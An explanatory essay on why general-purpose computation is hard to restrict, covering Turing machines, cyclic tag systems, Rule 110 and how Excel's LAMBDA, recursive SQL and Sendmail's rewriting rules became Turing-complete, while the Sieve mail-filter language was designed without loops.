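# Why general-purpose computation is hard to restrict: Turing completeness in ordinary software and the limits of chip-level controls

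## What makes a computer general-purpose

A general-purpose computer is a machine whose task depends on the program it runs. The same laptop can do accounts and play films with no change to its parts, whereas an old mechanical adding machine could only add. This flexibility raises the legal and policy question of whether a society can let people have computers and still decide which computations those computers perform. For example, a phone maker may want its phones to run only approved software, and a government may want to stop some groups from building a dangerous AI system while leaving similar hardware free for weather forecasting.

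General-purpose computation is hard to restrict because of a property that mathematicians identified in the 1930s. A machine that can follow a few simple kinds of instruction can carry out every computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. This property, called Turing completeness, is found in spreadsheets, database queries and mail filters as well as in programming languages. It mainly hinders rules about what people compute, while rules about how much they compute or who has the machine face different problems.

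### Turing's machine

In the mid-1930s the British mathematician Alan Turing was working on a problem in logic: is there a mechanical procedure that can determine whether any given statement in a certain formal system is provable? To show that there is none, he needed an exact definition of a mechanical procedure. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) starts with a person calculating on paper and reduces the activity to its smallest steps.

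A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape by following a finite table of rules. The tape is a row of squares, each blank or holding one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of internal states. Each rule specifies, for a given state and symbol, which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next.

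The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a small machine that adds two numbers. It represents a number n as a row of n + 1 ones, so 3 is `1111` and 4 is `11111`, with a single 0 between them on the tape. The machine erases the leftmost 1, moves right to the 0, replaces it with a 1, returns to the left end, erases one more 1 and halts. Eight ones remain, which represent 7. The machine's six rules work for numbers of any size because none of them depends on the length of the rows.

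A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited tape and unlimited time. According to the encyclopedia's entry, some functions it can compute may need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe. A job that no Turing machine can do is also beyond any real computer, but a real computer might need longer than a human lifetime to finish a job that some Turing machine can do.

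### One machine for every program

The adding machine only adds, and a different job needs a different table. Turing next designed one table that does the work of all the others. A machine with this table, called a universal machine, can carry out any other machine's program when given a description of it.

The description has to fit on a tape, so Turing turned tables of rules into plain text. A state becomes the letter D followed by some number of As, and a symbol becomes D followed by some number of Cs. The rule "in state 1, on a blank square, write 0, move right, go into state 2" becomes `DADDCRDAA;`, where the semicolon marks the end of the rule. Replacing each character with a digit gives 3133253117. Turing's first example, a machine with four rules that prints 0 and 1 alternately, becomes a 47-digit number.

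The universal machine starts with such a description at one end of its tape. In the space beyond, it keeps a running record of the imitated machine's tape contents, the square being scanned and the machine's current state. In each cycle, the universal machine compares the latest record with the rules to find the one that applies, marks what that rule requires, and copies out a new record with the change made. This takes only a few operations on text, such as finding a marked symbol, comparing two strings, copying and erasing. Programmers now call this kind of program an interpreter, meaning a program that runs other programs supplied to it as data.

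Harder tasks don't need ever more complicated machines. In *Computable Numbers and the Turing Machine, 1936*, part of The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook, the mathematician Andrew Hodges explains that a certain limited degree of complexity is enough, and beyond it more laborious tasks need only more storage. This creates the first difficulty for selective restriction. A manufacturer of single-purpose machines could supply adders and decline to build codebreakers, but a universal machine has no codebreaking part to leave out. The codebreaking instructions are text on the tape, which the machine copies and compares in the same way as any other text.

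### The Church–Turing thesis

According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can work out anything a person could work out by following a finite list of exact instructions, with pencil and paper and no ingenuity. If the thesis is right, Turing's definition is not too narrow, because no other kind of mechanical procedure can compute more than a machine with a tape and a table of rules. The thesis is also named after the American logician Alonzo Church because he proposed an equivalent definition in the same year as Turing, using a notation for repeated substitution called the lambda calculus.

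Nobody can prove the thesis in the ordinary way, because "following instructions without ingenuity" is an informal idea. The evidence for it is that independent attempts to make the idea exact all pick out the same set of computable functions, even though they look very different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* lists several of these attempts, including register machines, combinators, the logician Emil Post's systems for rewriting strings of symbols, and Markov algorithms, which are ordered lists of find-and-replace rules. The logician Kurt Gödel thought this agreement remarkable because it gave an absolute definition, one that does not depend on the notation chosen.

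Ninety years of evidence suggests that no kind of computer can compute more functions than an ordinary one, though weaker kinds exist. If so, regulators cannot restrict computation by permitting ordinary computers and licensing more capable kinds. The Church–Turing thesis does not cover speed, however, and one system can take a million times longer than another to compute the same functions.

### What "Turing-complete" means

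A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation a Turing machine can, given enough time and memory. The system can be a programming language, a set of spreadsheet formulas, a processor's instruction set or the rules of a game. Proving that a system is Turing-complete requires showing how to encode any Turing machine and its input in the system, how the system simulates the machine's steps, and how to decode the answer.

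No physical computer has unlimited memory, so strictly speaking, none is Turing-complete. Even a laptop has a finite, though vast, number of possible states. When computer scientists say "given enough time and memory", they are following a convention of ignoring this limit and asking only whether a system's rules restrict what it can compute. Hardly anyone objects to this convention for laptops, but people dispute whether it should apply to some of the more unusual candidates.

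A second subtlety is that the steps that encode the input and decode the output can do the computation themselves. Suppose the person preparing the input solves the problem first and writes the answer on a brick. Reading the brick gives the right answer, but the brick has computed nothing. For cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update together by one fixed rule, *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) rules this out by requiring the encoding and decoding to be computationally simpler than the computation credited to the system. The paper also observes that many published constructions leave these steps implicit and never measure how much work they involve, so it is worth checking them when a system is claimed to be universal.

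### Three ingredients

A computer needs very little to be general-purpose. In practice, people look for memory that can grow, choices that depend on the data, and repetition without a limit fixed in advance.

A system is not general-purpose if it lacks expandable memory, conditional choice or open-ended repetition. With a fixed amount of memory, it can tell only a limited number of situations apart, so it cannot, for example, check that brackets match in a text with deep enough nesting. Without conditional choice, it performs the same steps whatever the input. Without open-ended repetition, every program finishes within a number of steps that can be calculated in advance, which rules out any task whose length nobody can bound.

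The list suggests where to look for Turing completeness, but having all three ingredients does not prove it, because the machine must also be able to reach what it has stored. A machine whose only growing memory is a stack, where only the top item is accessible, has all three but is not Turing complete. Replacing the stack with a queue, which is read at the front and written at the back, makes the machine Turing complete, because it can reach any item by moving the items ahead of it to the back.

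The find-and-replace command in a text editor provides all three when someone runs it repeatedly. The text serves as memory, which grows whenever a replacement is longer than what it replaces. Matching provides choice, because a rule acts only if its pattern is present. Repetition comes from running the rules again until nothing matches. For example, one pass of the rule "replace `ba` with `ab`" swaps some neighbouring letters, and repeating it until no `ba` remains sorts any string of a's and b's into alphabetical order. The repetition is necessary because no fixed number of passes would sort strings of every length.

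Find-and-replace can also run a whole Turing machine. The tape is written as a line of text, with a letter for the current state just before the scanned symbol. A rule such as "in state B, on reading 0, write 1, move right, go into state C" becomes "replace `B0` with `1C`". A rule that moves left needs one replacement for each symbol that could come just before the state letter. The six rules of the adding machine described above become seven replacements this way. Starting from `A1111011111`, which is 3 and 4 with the machine in its first state, twelve replacements lead to `00H11111111`, where H marks the halt and the eight ones stand for 7. A machine that needs more room gets one further replacement, which adds a blank square whenever the state letter reaches the end of the text. Any table of rules can be translated mechanically in this way, so find-and-replace, repeated until nothing matches,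 is Turing-complete.

A program that works without repetition shows why general-purpose computation needs it. *A 2-ply minimax chess engine in 84,688 regular expressions* (Carlini, 2025) describes a list of find-and-replace commands that plays a legal and fairly sensible chess move when a computer applies each command once, in order. The text being edited serves as memory, holding a stack of values and a set of named variables. The program makes conditional choices by altering a marker at the start of the text, so that later patterns stop matching until another command restores it. But it cannot loop, because the list runs once from top to bottom. Carlini had to write out every repeated step in full, which is feasible because choosing a chess move by looking two half-turns ahead takes a bounded number of steps. Without loops, the list is not Turing-complete despite its length, while even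 a list of seven commands can belong to a Turing-complete system if the commands are repeated until they stop matching.

### A computer made of one rule about bits

A cyclic tag system is even simpler, since it only deletes and appends bits, but it is also Turing-complete. It has a string of bits and a short list of other bit strings, called productions, which it goes through in a fixed order. *Computability and Tiling Problems* (2023) sets out the rule. At each step, the system deletes the first bit of the string. If that bit was 1, it appends the current production to the end. Whatever the bit was, it then moves to the next production, returning to the first after the last. The system halts when the string is empty.

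The PostgreSQL wiki's *Cyclic Tag System* uses an example with the productions 110, 01 and 0000 and the starting string 1.

| Step | Production in turn | Bit deleted | String afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | 1 |
| 1 | 110 | 1 | 110 |
| 2 | 01 | 1 | 1001 |
| 3 | 0000 | 1 | 0010000 |
| 4 | 110 | 0 | 010000 |
| 5 | 01 | 0 | 10000 |
| 6 | 0000 | 1 | 00000000 |
| 7 to 14 | each in turn | 0 every time | one zero fewer at each step, empty after step 14 |

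At step 4 the current production is 110, but the deleted bit is 0, so the system appends nothing. At step 6 it deletes the last remaining 1 and appends four zeros. Only zeros are left after that, so the system appends nothing more and the string shrinks until it is empty.

This run computes nothing useful, but it has the three ingredients in nearly their simplest form: a string that can grow, a single bit that decides whether it does, and a list that repeats. Some systems of this kind never stop. For example, with the single production 1 and the starting string 1, each step deletes the 1 and adds it back.

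### Universality by imitation

In 1985 the physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectured that a cellular automaton named Rule 110 is capable of universal computation. From the rule's table, it is hard to believe that it can run any program. Matthew Cook worked out a proof while assisting Wolfram with a book, and published it in 2004 in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*. As an intermediate step, he invented cyclic tag systems and proved that they are universal too.

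Rule 110 updates every bit in an endless row at the same time. A 0 becomes a 1 if the bit on its right is 1, and a 1 becomes a 0 if the bits on both sides are 1. All other bits stay the same.

Programming Rule 110 directly, bit by bit, would be hopeless. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram describes an indirect approach, which is to show that Rule 110 can imitate every member of a class of systems already known to include universal ones. If system X can imitate system Y, and Y can run any program, then X can run any program by imitating Y as Y runs it. The proof must show that Rule 110 can simulate a laptop, because a laptop's ability to simulate Rule 110 is no evidence of Rule 110's power.

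*A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) gives explicit instructions for each of the chain's three links. The first link turns a Turing machine into a tag system, an older device that works on symbols instead of bits. At each step, a tag system removes a fixed number of symbols from the front of its string, then appends a string that depends only on the first symbol removed. Even a tag system with only three rules can work through the "3x + 1" sequence, in which an even number is halved and an odd one is tripled and increased by one.

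The second link turns the tag system into a cyclic tag system. If the tag system has n different symbols, each becomes a block of n bits with a single 1 in its own position. The first symbol is a 1 followed by n − 1 zeros, the second is a 0, a 1 and then zeros, and so on. The n rules become a list of productions in the same order. As the cyclic tag system works through a block, it reaches the 1 exactly when the matching production has its turn, so it adds the right string to the end. The original tag system also discards further symbols without acting on them. To copy that, the list continues with n empty productions for each discarded symbol, so those blocks add nothing.

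The third link is the difficult one. Rule 110 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide, and the construction uses these as its working parts. The starting row has a central stretch that encodes the cyclic tag system's string, a repeating pattern on the right that encodes the productions, and a repeating pattern on the left that acts as a clock. Collisions determine whether a production is added to the string or erased. Cook's recipe produces a starting row that eventually generates the bits 01101001101000 if and only if the original Turing machine halts.

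Cotler and colleagues checked whether Rule 110's elaborate starting row does the computing itself, as the person with the brick does. They found that, across the whole chain, both the translation and the slowdown are polynomial, meaning that they grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the job. Rule 110 therefore passes their stricter test, but it needs a prepared pattern stretching endlessly in both directions, which is a larger concession than a blank tape.

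Cook gives a Turing machine with only two states and five symbols that imitates Rule 110. Because Rule 110 can imitate every other computer, this machine can too, although the programs for it are enormous.

New cases of Turing completeness are easy to find because a system only has to imitate another that has already been proven Turing-complete. In a spreadsheet, for example, it is enough to reproduce the two sentences that define Rule 110, or the rule for cyclic tag systems, rather than build a Turing machine from scratch. Existing proofs establish the rest. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, a running catalogue of such discoveries by the writer Gwern Branwen, treats any kind of search-and-replace as a warning sign that a system may contain a tag system or cellular automaton, and argues that the hard part is writing a useful system that isn't Turing-complete. Because it is a catalogue of successes,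 it can't establish how often useful systems turn out to be Turing-complete.

*Surprisingly Turing-Complete* lists systems ranging from vector graphics and slide animations to the card game Magic: The Gathering, and hardly any of their designers set out to build a computer.

### AI chips and the quantity of computation

So far, this section has covered what a machine can compute given enough time. For modern AI, speed matters too. Today's AI models are neural networks, which are very large collections of numbers called weights. A computer multiplies and adds these weights together with the input to produce an output. This work is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic step on non-integer numbers. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with a thousand rows each takes about two billion FLOPs, and a large model does far more than that to write a sentence.

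An AI chip is a processor built to do this arithmetic very fast, performing many more multiplications at once than an ordinary processor. These chips are usually linked in large groups, and developers use them to train models and to run them. Training adjusts a model's weights little by little over an enormous body of examples, and for the largest models it occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running a model uses the weights, now fixed, to answer a request. A single request takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training, but requests from millions of users can add up to a large total.

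Both jobs consist of the same multiplications and additions, all of which a laptop can perform. AI chips can't compute anything that a laptop can't, but they are much faster. Training a large model takes a few months on AI chips and would take many lifetimes on a laptop.

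## Spreadsheets and database queries as computers

A general-purpose computer needs memory, choices that depend on the data, and repetition without a limit fixed in advance. For years, Microsoft Excel's formulas and the database language SQL had only the first two. SQL gained the third in 1999 and Excel's formulas in 2020, in both cases through a feature that solved an everyday problem.

### What a grid of formulas can do

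A spreadsheet cell holds either a value or a formula, and a formula can refer to other cells. If A1 holds a price and B1 holds `=A1*1.2`, B1 shows the price with 20% tax, and Excel recalculates it whenever the price changes. The cells act as memory, and the `IF` function lets a formula choose between two values depending on a test. For example, `=IF(A1>100, A1*0.9, A1)` takes 10% off any price above 100.

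These two features are enough to run Rule 110, the universal cellular automaton from the previous section, for a limited time. Suppose the first row of a sheet holds the starting bits. Cell B2 then needs this formula:

`=IF(B1=0, C1, IF(AND(A1=1, C1=1), 0, 1))`

This is the automaton's rule, with B1 as the old bit and A1 and C1 as its neighbours. Copying the formula across the second row performs one update, and copying it across each further row performs another.

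Every update uses a row, and an Excel sheet has only 1,048,576 rows. Before the computation starts, the user also has to decide how many steps to allow and copy the formula that many times. Microsoft Research makes this objection to Felienne Hermans's Turing machine in Excel, which also uses one row per step.

As a workaround, users can set Excel to recalculate the sheet repeatedly. In *Announcing LAMBDA*, Brian Jones (2020), who was Excel's head of product, acknowledged that this imitates a loop to some extent but pointed out that it isn't part of the formula language. He called looping one of the big missing pieces.

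### Functions that call themselves

Excel's users also had a more ordinary complaint, which was that reusing a formula meant copying it. One of Jones's examples is a column of station IDs, each with a US state in the middle. Extracting the state takes a long formula, which the user copies into every row. If the formula has a mistake, the user has to find and correct every copy. `LAMBDA` lets the user write the formula once, give it a name such as `GETLOCATION`, and use that name like any built-in function.

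Before this, users could only call the 600 or so functions that came with Excel, Microsoft researcher Simon Peyton Jones said in a talk quoted in InfoQ's *The Excel Formula Language Is Now Turing-Complete*. Excel also accepted new functions written in JavaScript, but he didn't really count those because ordinary users can't write them.

A function made with `LAMBDA` can call other functions, including itself. Here is a short example, which the user would save under the name `STEPS`:

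`=LAMBDA(n, IF(n=1, 0, 1 + STEPS(IF(ISEVEN(n), n/2, 3*n+1))))`

`STEPS` counts how many steps a number takes to reach 1 in the "3x + 1" sequence from the previous section. For the number 1 the answer is 0. For any other number the answer is one more than the answer for the next number in the sequence. `STEPS(6)` calls `STEPS(3)`, which calls `STEPS(10)`, and the calls continue through 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2, reaching 1 after eight steps. `STEPS(27)` takes 111 steps. The formula doesn't specify how many times to repeat, whereas a user working with copied rows would have had to guess how many rows were needed.

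Jones's own example of recursion always finishes. The function removes unwanted characters from a piece of text by taking the first character on a list, deleting it from the text, and then calling itself with the rest of the list, which gets shorter with each call. Excel could have allowed only recursion of this kind, where an input clearly shrinks, but it puts no such condition on `LAMBDA`. The first version's implementation had some limits, which Microsoft Research expected to lift.

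Excel could already run any program through scripts in Visual Basic or JavaScript, but `LAMBDA` gave its formulas the same computational power. Administrators who blocked scripts for security reasons used to leave users with a language that couldn't loop, but now users can write loops in formulas. Blocking scripts is still worthwhile because a script can delete files or send mail, while a `LAMBDA` function only calculates a value for a cell.

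### Recursion without names

Suppose Microsoft had wanted reusable functions without loops. The obvious rule would be that no function may mention its own name. Microsoft Research points out that recursion doesn't need names, because one function can be an input to another. The following formula calculates 3 × 2 × 1 without naming either of its functions:

`=LAMBDA(f, f(f, 3))(LAMBDA(self, n, IF(n=0, 1, n*self(self, n-1))))`

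The second `LAMBDA` takes two inputs, a function called `self` and a number. The first `LAMBDA` receives the second as its input and calls it with that same function as `self` and 3 as the number. The second `LAMBDA` can then call itself through `self`. It multiplies 3 by the result for 2, which is 2 times the result for 1, and so on down to 0, where the result is 1. The final answer is 6.

A fixed-point combinator is a function that automates this trick, so the person writing the formula doesn't have to pass the copy along by hand. It takes a function with a gap where the recursive call should go and returns the same function with the gap filled by the function itself. Microsoft Research used one to define the factorial function in Excel and ran it as an early stress test of `LAMBDA`. Calling a function by name is much more convenient, so the combinator matters mainly because it proves that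 a ban on self-reference would not prevent recursion.

An effective ban would have to stop functions from receiving themselves as inputs. Some programming languages do this by checking what type of input each function accepts, but Excel's formulas have almost no such checking. Refusing all functions as inputs would be simpler, but it would also rule out useful tools such as `MAP`, which applies a chosen function to every value in a range.

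### Why early SQL was weak

A database stores information in tables, and an SQL query describes which rows to retrieve. The basic operations are choosing columns, filtering rows, calculating totals, and joining tables by combining rows that match. For example, a query might join a table of customers to a table of orders and keep the orders above £100.

Without recursion, a query performs each operation a fixed number of times on tables of finite size, so it always finishes. Reading the query is also enough to set an upper limit on the computation it needs. Joining two tables of a thousand rows each produces at most a million rows, and each further table of that size multiplies the limit by a thousand. *Expressiveness and Complexity*, part of a textbook on database theory, describes the ideal query language as one that can express most useful queries while guaranteeing that all of them need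 only a reasonable amount of computation. Course slides from Virginia Tech still state that query languages are not expected to be Turing-complete.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. In *Limited complexity requirement?*, a 2004 discussion on a web standards mailing list, one contributor noted that a handful of joins can make a query practically insoluble. Joining ten tables of a thousand rows each can produce 10<sup>30</sup> combinations. A computer listing a billion per second would need about 30 trillion years to list them all. Still, an administrator can see the ten joins in the query's text and refuse to run it.

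The restriction also ruled out some simple questions. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh use a table of flights between cities. To find every city within one stop of Edinburgh, a query joins the flights table to itself, and each further stop needs another join. No fixed number of joins can find every city reachable with any number of stops. Manufacturers had the same problem with parts lists, because parts contain smaller parts, to a depth that varies by product.

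Before 1999, people worked around this by fetching rows into a separate program and looping there, or by using a vendor extension such as Oracle's `CONNECT BY`. According to *Language-Integrated Recursive Queries* (Herlihy, Shaikhha and colleagues, 2025), the repeated trips between program and database were much slower than a single recursive query.

### How recursive queries removed the guarantees

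The SQL:1999 standard added recursive queries, written using `WITH RECURSIVE`. A recursive query has a starting part and a repeating part. *WITH Queries (Common Table Expressions)*, a manual page for the widely used free database system PostgreSQL, explains how such a query runs. The database evaluates the starting part and puts the resulting rows in a working table. It then runs the repeating part on the working table, adds the new rows to the final result, and makes them the next working table. It repeats this step until a pass produces no rows.

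In the flights example, the starting part supplies Edinburgh. The first pass finds the cities with a direct flight from Edinburgh, the second finds the cities one flight beyond those, and so on.

The manual warns that a recursive query can loop indefinitely, and Herlihy and colleagues trace this to two causes. The first is repeated rows. If there are flights both ways between Edinburgh and London, for example, the query can keep finding the two cities in turn. Joining the two parts of the query with `UNION` instead of `UNION ALL` prevents this, because PostgreSQL then discards any row it has already found.

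The second cause is arithmetic. If the query also counts the flights taken so far, the rows are Edinburgh with 0, London with 1, Edinburgh with 2, and so on. No two rows are the same, so `UNION` discards nothing and the query never ends. Joining text has the same effect, because it can produce ever longer strings.

Without the counter, the query must finish. If the table contains 500 cities, there are only 500 different rows to find, and every pass except the last must find at least one new row. Herlihy and colleagues use this reasoning to define a safe kind of recursive query, which discards duplicates and creates no new values. Their software library can reject other queries before they reach the database. Users can switch off individual rules, since many queries with a counter do finish. All seven database systems in their survey allow arithmetic inside recursive queries.

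Recursion also makes it hard to predict how much computation a query will need, because the query's text no longer shows how many passes it will make. In practice, database operators rely on time limits. *Working with CTEs (Common Table Expressions)*, from the documentation of the commercial database service Snowflake, explains that a badly built recursive query can keep running until it times out. A time limit restricts how much a query computes, whatever the query is for, and it stops queries that need another minute as well as those that would never finish.

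### Gierth's query, pass by pass

The programmer Andrew Gierth showed that recursive SQL is Turing-complete by writing a query that runs a cyclic tag system. The query is on the PostgreSQL wiki, with the example traced in the previous section (productions 110, 01 and 0000, starting string 1).

The query stores each bit as a row of three numbers: how many passes have run, the bit's position in the string (counting from 0), and the bit itself. The starting string is the single row (0, 0, 1). A second table stores the productions in the same way, except that the first number identifies the production, so 110 becomes (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 2, 0).

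On each pass, the query divides the number of completed passes by 3 and uses the remainder to choose the production. It then looks at the bit in position 0:

- If that bit is 1, a join matches it with every bit of the chosen production. The matched bits go at the end of the string, and the original 1 disappears.
- If that bit is 0, the join finds no match and the query drops the row.

All the other bits move down one position. For example, the second pass starts with 110, and its last two bits move down to positions 0 and 1. Because the first bit is 1 and the current production is 01, the join adds a 0 at position 2 and a 1 at position 3, making the string 1001. The query places the new bits starting at the old string's highest position, which is free after the move.

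Each pass corresponds to the step with the same number in the earlier trace.

| Pass | Bits that move down | Bits the join adds | String afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 110 at positions 0 to 2 | 110 |
| 2 | 10 | 01 at positions 2 and 3 | 1001 |
| 3 | 001 | 0000 at positions 3 to 6 | 0010000 |
| 4 | 010000 | none | 010000 |
| 5 | 10000 | none | 10000 |
| 6 | 0000 | 0000 at positions 4 to 7 | 00000000 |
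| 7 to 13 | all but the first 0 | none | seven zeros, shrinking to one |
| 14 | none | none | empty |

The fourteenth pass produces no rows, so the database stops. The final result has 62 rows because it includes the starting string and every string produced along the way.

Besides recursion, Gierth's query needs a join that keeps unmatched rows, a conditional expression and a way to find the highest position. To run a different cyclic tag system, a user changes the productions, their number and the starting string. The query could read all of these from ordinary tables, and its text would then be the same for every program. An administrator who approved that text would be approving an interpreter, and could not tell from the text which programs it would run.

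### Puzzles and games in SQL

PostgreSQL gained recursive queries in 2009. In *sudoku in an sql statement*, Moncure (2009) told a PostgreSQL mailing list about an Oracle user's query that solves Sudoku. In the same thread, Marcin Mańk posted a PostgreSQL version that ran in less than half a second and asked whether recursive SQL was Turing-complete.

The Sudoku query depends on recursion and functions for cutting and joining text. It stores a grid as a string of 81 characters. Each pass takes the next blank in every unfinished grid, makes a copy of the grid for each digit that fits, and drops the grid if none fits. Jay's *Solving Sudoku in Pure SQL* uses the same two features in SQLite, a small database system that other programs can include. Sudoku doesn't need open-ended repetition, since no puzzle has more than 81 blanks.

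Tetris is a better demonstration, because a game can last any length of time. *Building Tetris in a SQL Query!* (Faria, 2025) presents a playable version for PostgreSQL. Each pass of the recursive query draws one frame, at 60 frames per second. The working table has a single row holding the score, the falling piece and the board. The board is a list of true and false values, with a hidden column that is always full, so a piece moving past the edge registers as a collision.

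| What the game needs | What provides it |
|---|---|
| Repetition | the recursive query, with one pass per frame |
| Memory | a row of numbers and lists that each pass replaces |
| Choices | conditional expressions, and joins that compare the piece with the board |
| A steady pace | a PostgreSQL function that pauses the query |
| A picture during play | a short function in PostgreSQL's scripting language that sends each frame as a notice |
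| Key presses | a separate script that writes them to a table, and an extension that reads the table over a second connection |

The first three rows list what a general-purpose computer needs, and SQL provides all of it. The other rows concern contact with the outside world, which Turing completeness doesn't help with. For instance, the query needs a second connection because a running PostgreSQL query reads the tables as they were when it began, so the game wouldn't register any key pressed later. The game logic fits in one query, but nobody could play the game without these extra parts.

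An earlier version, *PostgreTETRIS* (2023), relies on PostgreSQL's scripting language, which has ordinary loops, so it is weak evidence of what queries alone can compute. Faria's version wastes memory because PostgreSQL keeps every row a recursive query produces until the query ends. Ten minutes of play leaves about 36,000 old frames in storage.

### How useful features brought universality

Hardly anyone uses these features to build general-purpose computers. Hirn and Grust report in *A Fix for the Fixation on Fixpoints* that recursive SQL is still used mainly for simple jobs such as parts lists and reachability. In Excel, the practical appeal of `LAMBDA` was that people could correct a formula in one place. One user quoted by InfoQ preferred it to Visual Basic because it would run faster and be easier to check. In the same article, the programming author Mike James dismissed `LAMBDA` as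 an academic curiosity.

Microsoft deliberately made Excel's formula language universal. Microsoft Research had been working with the Excel team to turn formulas into a full programming language, and both announced the result as Turing-complete. Users who only wanted reusable formulas got the same language.

In both products, the new feature was powerful because it could be combined with existing ones. Recursion that only follows links between existing rows always finishes, and so does arithmetic in a non-recursive query. SQL became Turing-complete when queries could combine the two. To keep the guarantee that every query finishes, its designers could have banned arithmetic inside recursive queries, but then a query that finds every city reachable from Edinburgh couldn't count the stops on the way.

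## Mail filters and text-editor macros as computers

Mail software had open-ended repetition almost from the start, while Excel's formulas and SQL worked for years without it. The mail program Sendmail, begun in 1981, applies find-and-replace rules to addresses and repeats each rule until it stops matching.

### Why addresses needed rewriting

Around 1980, mail travelled over several networks with different address formats. A user called eric on a machine called ucb would have been `eric@ucb` on the Arpanet, `ucb:eric` on Berkeley's BerkNET, and `ucb!eric` on UUCP, which passed messages between computers over telephone lines. Some addresses mixed these formats, and sites could reasonably disagree about how to read them. For example, `foo!bar@baz` could mean "send this to baz over the Arpanet, for forwarding to foo" or "send this to foo over UUCP, for forwarding to baz".

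Eric Allman worked on a database project at Berkeley that had the computer science division's only Arpanet connection, which colleagues wanted to use mostly for mail. As Allman recounts in *Sendmail*, his first program, delivermail, chose a network by looking at the punctuation in the address. It didn't change the addresses inside the message, so people often received mail they couldn't reply to. Its successor, Sendmail, rewrote those addresses in the style of the receiving network, so it could turn `ucsfcgl!tef` into `tef@ucsfcgl.UUCP`, for example.

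Sendmail kept its rewriting rules in a configuration file so that each site could have its own. In his original paper on the program, *SENDMAIL*, Allman describes the rules as an ordered list of patterns and replacements. When a pattern matches, Sendmail makes the replacement and tries the same rule again, moving to the next rule only when the pattern no longer matches.

O'Reilly's *Rewrite Once Prefix*, from a handbook for Sendmail administrators, shows why this is useful. The following rule removes surplus dots from the end of an address:

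`R $* ..        $1.`

The R marks a rule. The left side matches any text (`$*`) followed by two dots. The right side puts that text back (`$1`), followed by one dot. An address ending in five dots loses one at each rewrite, and after four rewrites the rule no longer matches. Without repetition, the administrator would have to guess the most dots anyone might type.

The handbook's next example goes wrong. It is meant to put angle brackets around an address:

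`R $*        <$1>`

Since `$*` matches anything, it also matches the rule's output. The address `xxx` becomes `<xxx>`, then `<<xxx>>`, and so on until Sendmail reports that the text has grown too long.

These two rules contain the three ingredients of a general-purpose computer. The address serves as memory that can grow, the pattern acts as a conditional, and the rule repeats for as long as the text matches. Allman later wrote that the configuration file "was really a programming language", with subroutines and loops. He thought such languages could be useful in complex systems, but noted that giving one to users turns every configuration task into a programming problem.

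### A Turing machine that subtracts

In September 1998 Peter van Heusden wrote a Turing machine in Sendmail's rules. His *A Turing machine based subtractor implemented in Sendmail* packages it so that people can try it without setting up a mail server. The user starts Sendmail in a test mode, then enters the name of a rule set and an address to apply it to. To calculate 2 − 1, the user enters `tStart 1 1 0 1`. `tStart` is the rule set, and the "address" is the tape, with two 1s for the number 2, a 0 as a separator, and one 1 for the number 1.

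The machine moves back and forth along the tape, removing a 1 from the first number for each 1 in the second. It only works if the first number is larger. One way to carry out the sum is as follows:

| Tape | What the machine does next |
|---|---|
| 1 1 0 1 | Moves right to the last 1 and erases it |
| 1 1 0 | Moves back to the left end and erases the first 1 |
| 1 0 | Moves right again, finds nothing after the 0, and stops |

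One 1 remains in front of the separator, so the answer is 1.

As in the find-and-replace machine described earlier, a letter on the tape can show the machine's position and state. If A means "moving right", the rule for passing over a 1 is:

`R $* A 1 $*        $1 1 A $2`

The rule swaps the A and the 1 and leaves whatever is on either side of them in place. Sendmail repeats the rule, so this one line moves the A past a whole row of 1s. Returning to an earlier rule in the list requires a subroutine call, and a set of rules can call itself.

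Subtraction on its own is weak evidence of Turing completeness. It doesn't need a Turing machine, since a single rule that replaces `1 0 1` with `0` removes a 1 from each number at every rewrite. Equally weak evidence comes from a more famous Sendmail program that solves the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. The puzzle doesn't need open-ended repetition, because *n* discs take 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, a number known before starting. On a mailing list about the history of Unix, Dave Horsfall took the program as proof that Sendmail is Turing-complete.

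The better argument is that van Heusden's method also works for machines that do things other than subtraction, because a different table of rules gives a different machine and the translation into Sendmail's notation is mechanical. Finch (2020), replying to Horsfall in *The most surprising Unix programs*, made the more general point that a loop around pattern-based rewriting very easily becomes Turing-complete, and that Unix mail programs often have such a loop.

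### The limits in the program itself

All this is true of the rule language, but the program that runs it has limits. In FreeBSD's *parseaddr.c*, the source file that applies the rules, Sendmail counts its attempts to match each rule. If it tries the same rule more than 100 times in a row, it reports an infinite loop and abandons the rule set. The rule above would therefore fail on a row of a hundred 1s, although it would have finished at the next attempt. The file also limits the length of the rewritten text and how deeply rule sets can call one another. *SYSERR(root)* (Folk, 2010) quotes an error message that gives the depth limit as 50.

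With these limits in place, Sendmail can't run every program. Claims of Turing completeness conventionally ignore a machine's finite memory, though it is debatable whether they should also ignore a limit of 100 attempts that a programmer chose deliberately. But the limits are numbers in the source code, and anyone who compiles Sendmail can raise them without changing the rules.

The counter is there to catch mistakes such as the endless angle brackets. It can't distinguish a mistake from a long calculation, but rewriting an ordinary address is a small job that never takes a hundred rewrites, so a low limit doesn't interfere with legitimate use.

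### Sieve, a filter language without loops

Administrators write Sendmail's rules for their own servers. Users also want rules for their mail, for example to file messages from a particular sender, and those rules may have to run on a server that belongs to somebody else. Sieve is a language designed for this situation. A Sieve script runs when a message reaches the user's mailbox, and a simple one looks like this:

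`if size :over 100K { discard; }`

This rule throws away any message larger than 100 kilobytes. Other tests check the sender or the subject line, and other actions file the message in a folder, forward it or reject it.

In *Sieve*, the first standard for the language, Showalter (2001) wrote that users should be unable to do anything "more complex (and dangerous)" than write simple mail filters. He explained that the language "is not Turing-complete" because it has no variables and no way to write a loop or a function. It also can't start other programs. This is a separate protection, since a script that can't loop could still do damage if it could run a program that deletes files.

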